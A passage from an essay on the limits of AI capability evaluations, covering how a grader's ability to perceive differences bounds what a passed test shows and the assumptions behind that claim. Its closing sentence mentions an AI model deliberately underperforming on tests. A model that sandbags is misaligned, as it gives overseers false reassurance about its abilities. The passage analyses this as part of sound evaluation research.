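Asking harder questions or prompting the model better may improve its answers, but only a grader who perceives more differences can raise this minimum. OpenAI's framework also treats test results as a lower bound, but it does so because better prompts and tools might later bring out more of the model's ability. Mahran's limit would remain even if testers had already found the best possible prompts.

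Grading can become more discerning without a more expert grader. Running an exploit separates working attacks from broken ones that look equally good when read, as with the FreeBSD flaw. Several graders together can also detect more than any one of them, but only if each notices differences that the others miss.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The model's reply depends only on what it perceives of the current input, so it has no memory of earlier questions.
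- A grader or model either can or can't tell two inputs apart, with nothing in between.
- The grader tries every possible input, which is impossible in practice. A real pass therefore establishes less than the theory allows.
- An acceptable reply exists for every input, and it reaches the grader unchanged.

A system can also perceive a difference without being able to do anything with it. A program that only copies its input passes the echo test, but it can't diagnose a patient or write an exploit. The theory therefore guarantees only a minimum level of perception, which a task may require but which is never enough to complete it.

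The guarantee also covers only tests that the grader can mark correctly. If a reader had passed the ChatGPT First Proof solution that contained the invented theorem, that pass would not have shown even a minimum level of mathematical ability. A flawed grader can therefore overestimate a model and still be unable to measure how much further its real abilities extend. Deliberate underperformance is a separate source of false reassurance, so any argument that a model is safe because it failed a test must also assume that it didn't underperform on purpose.
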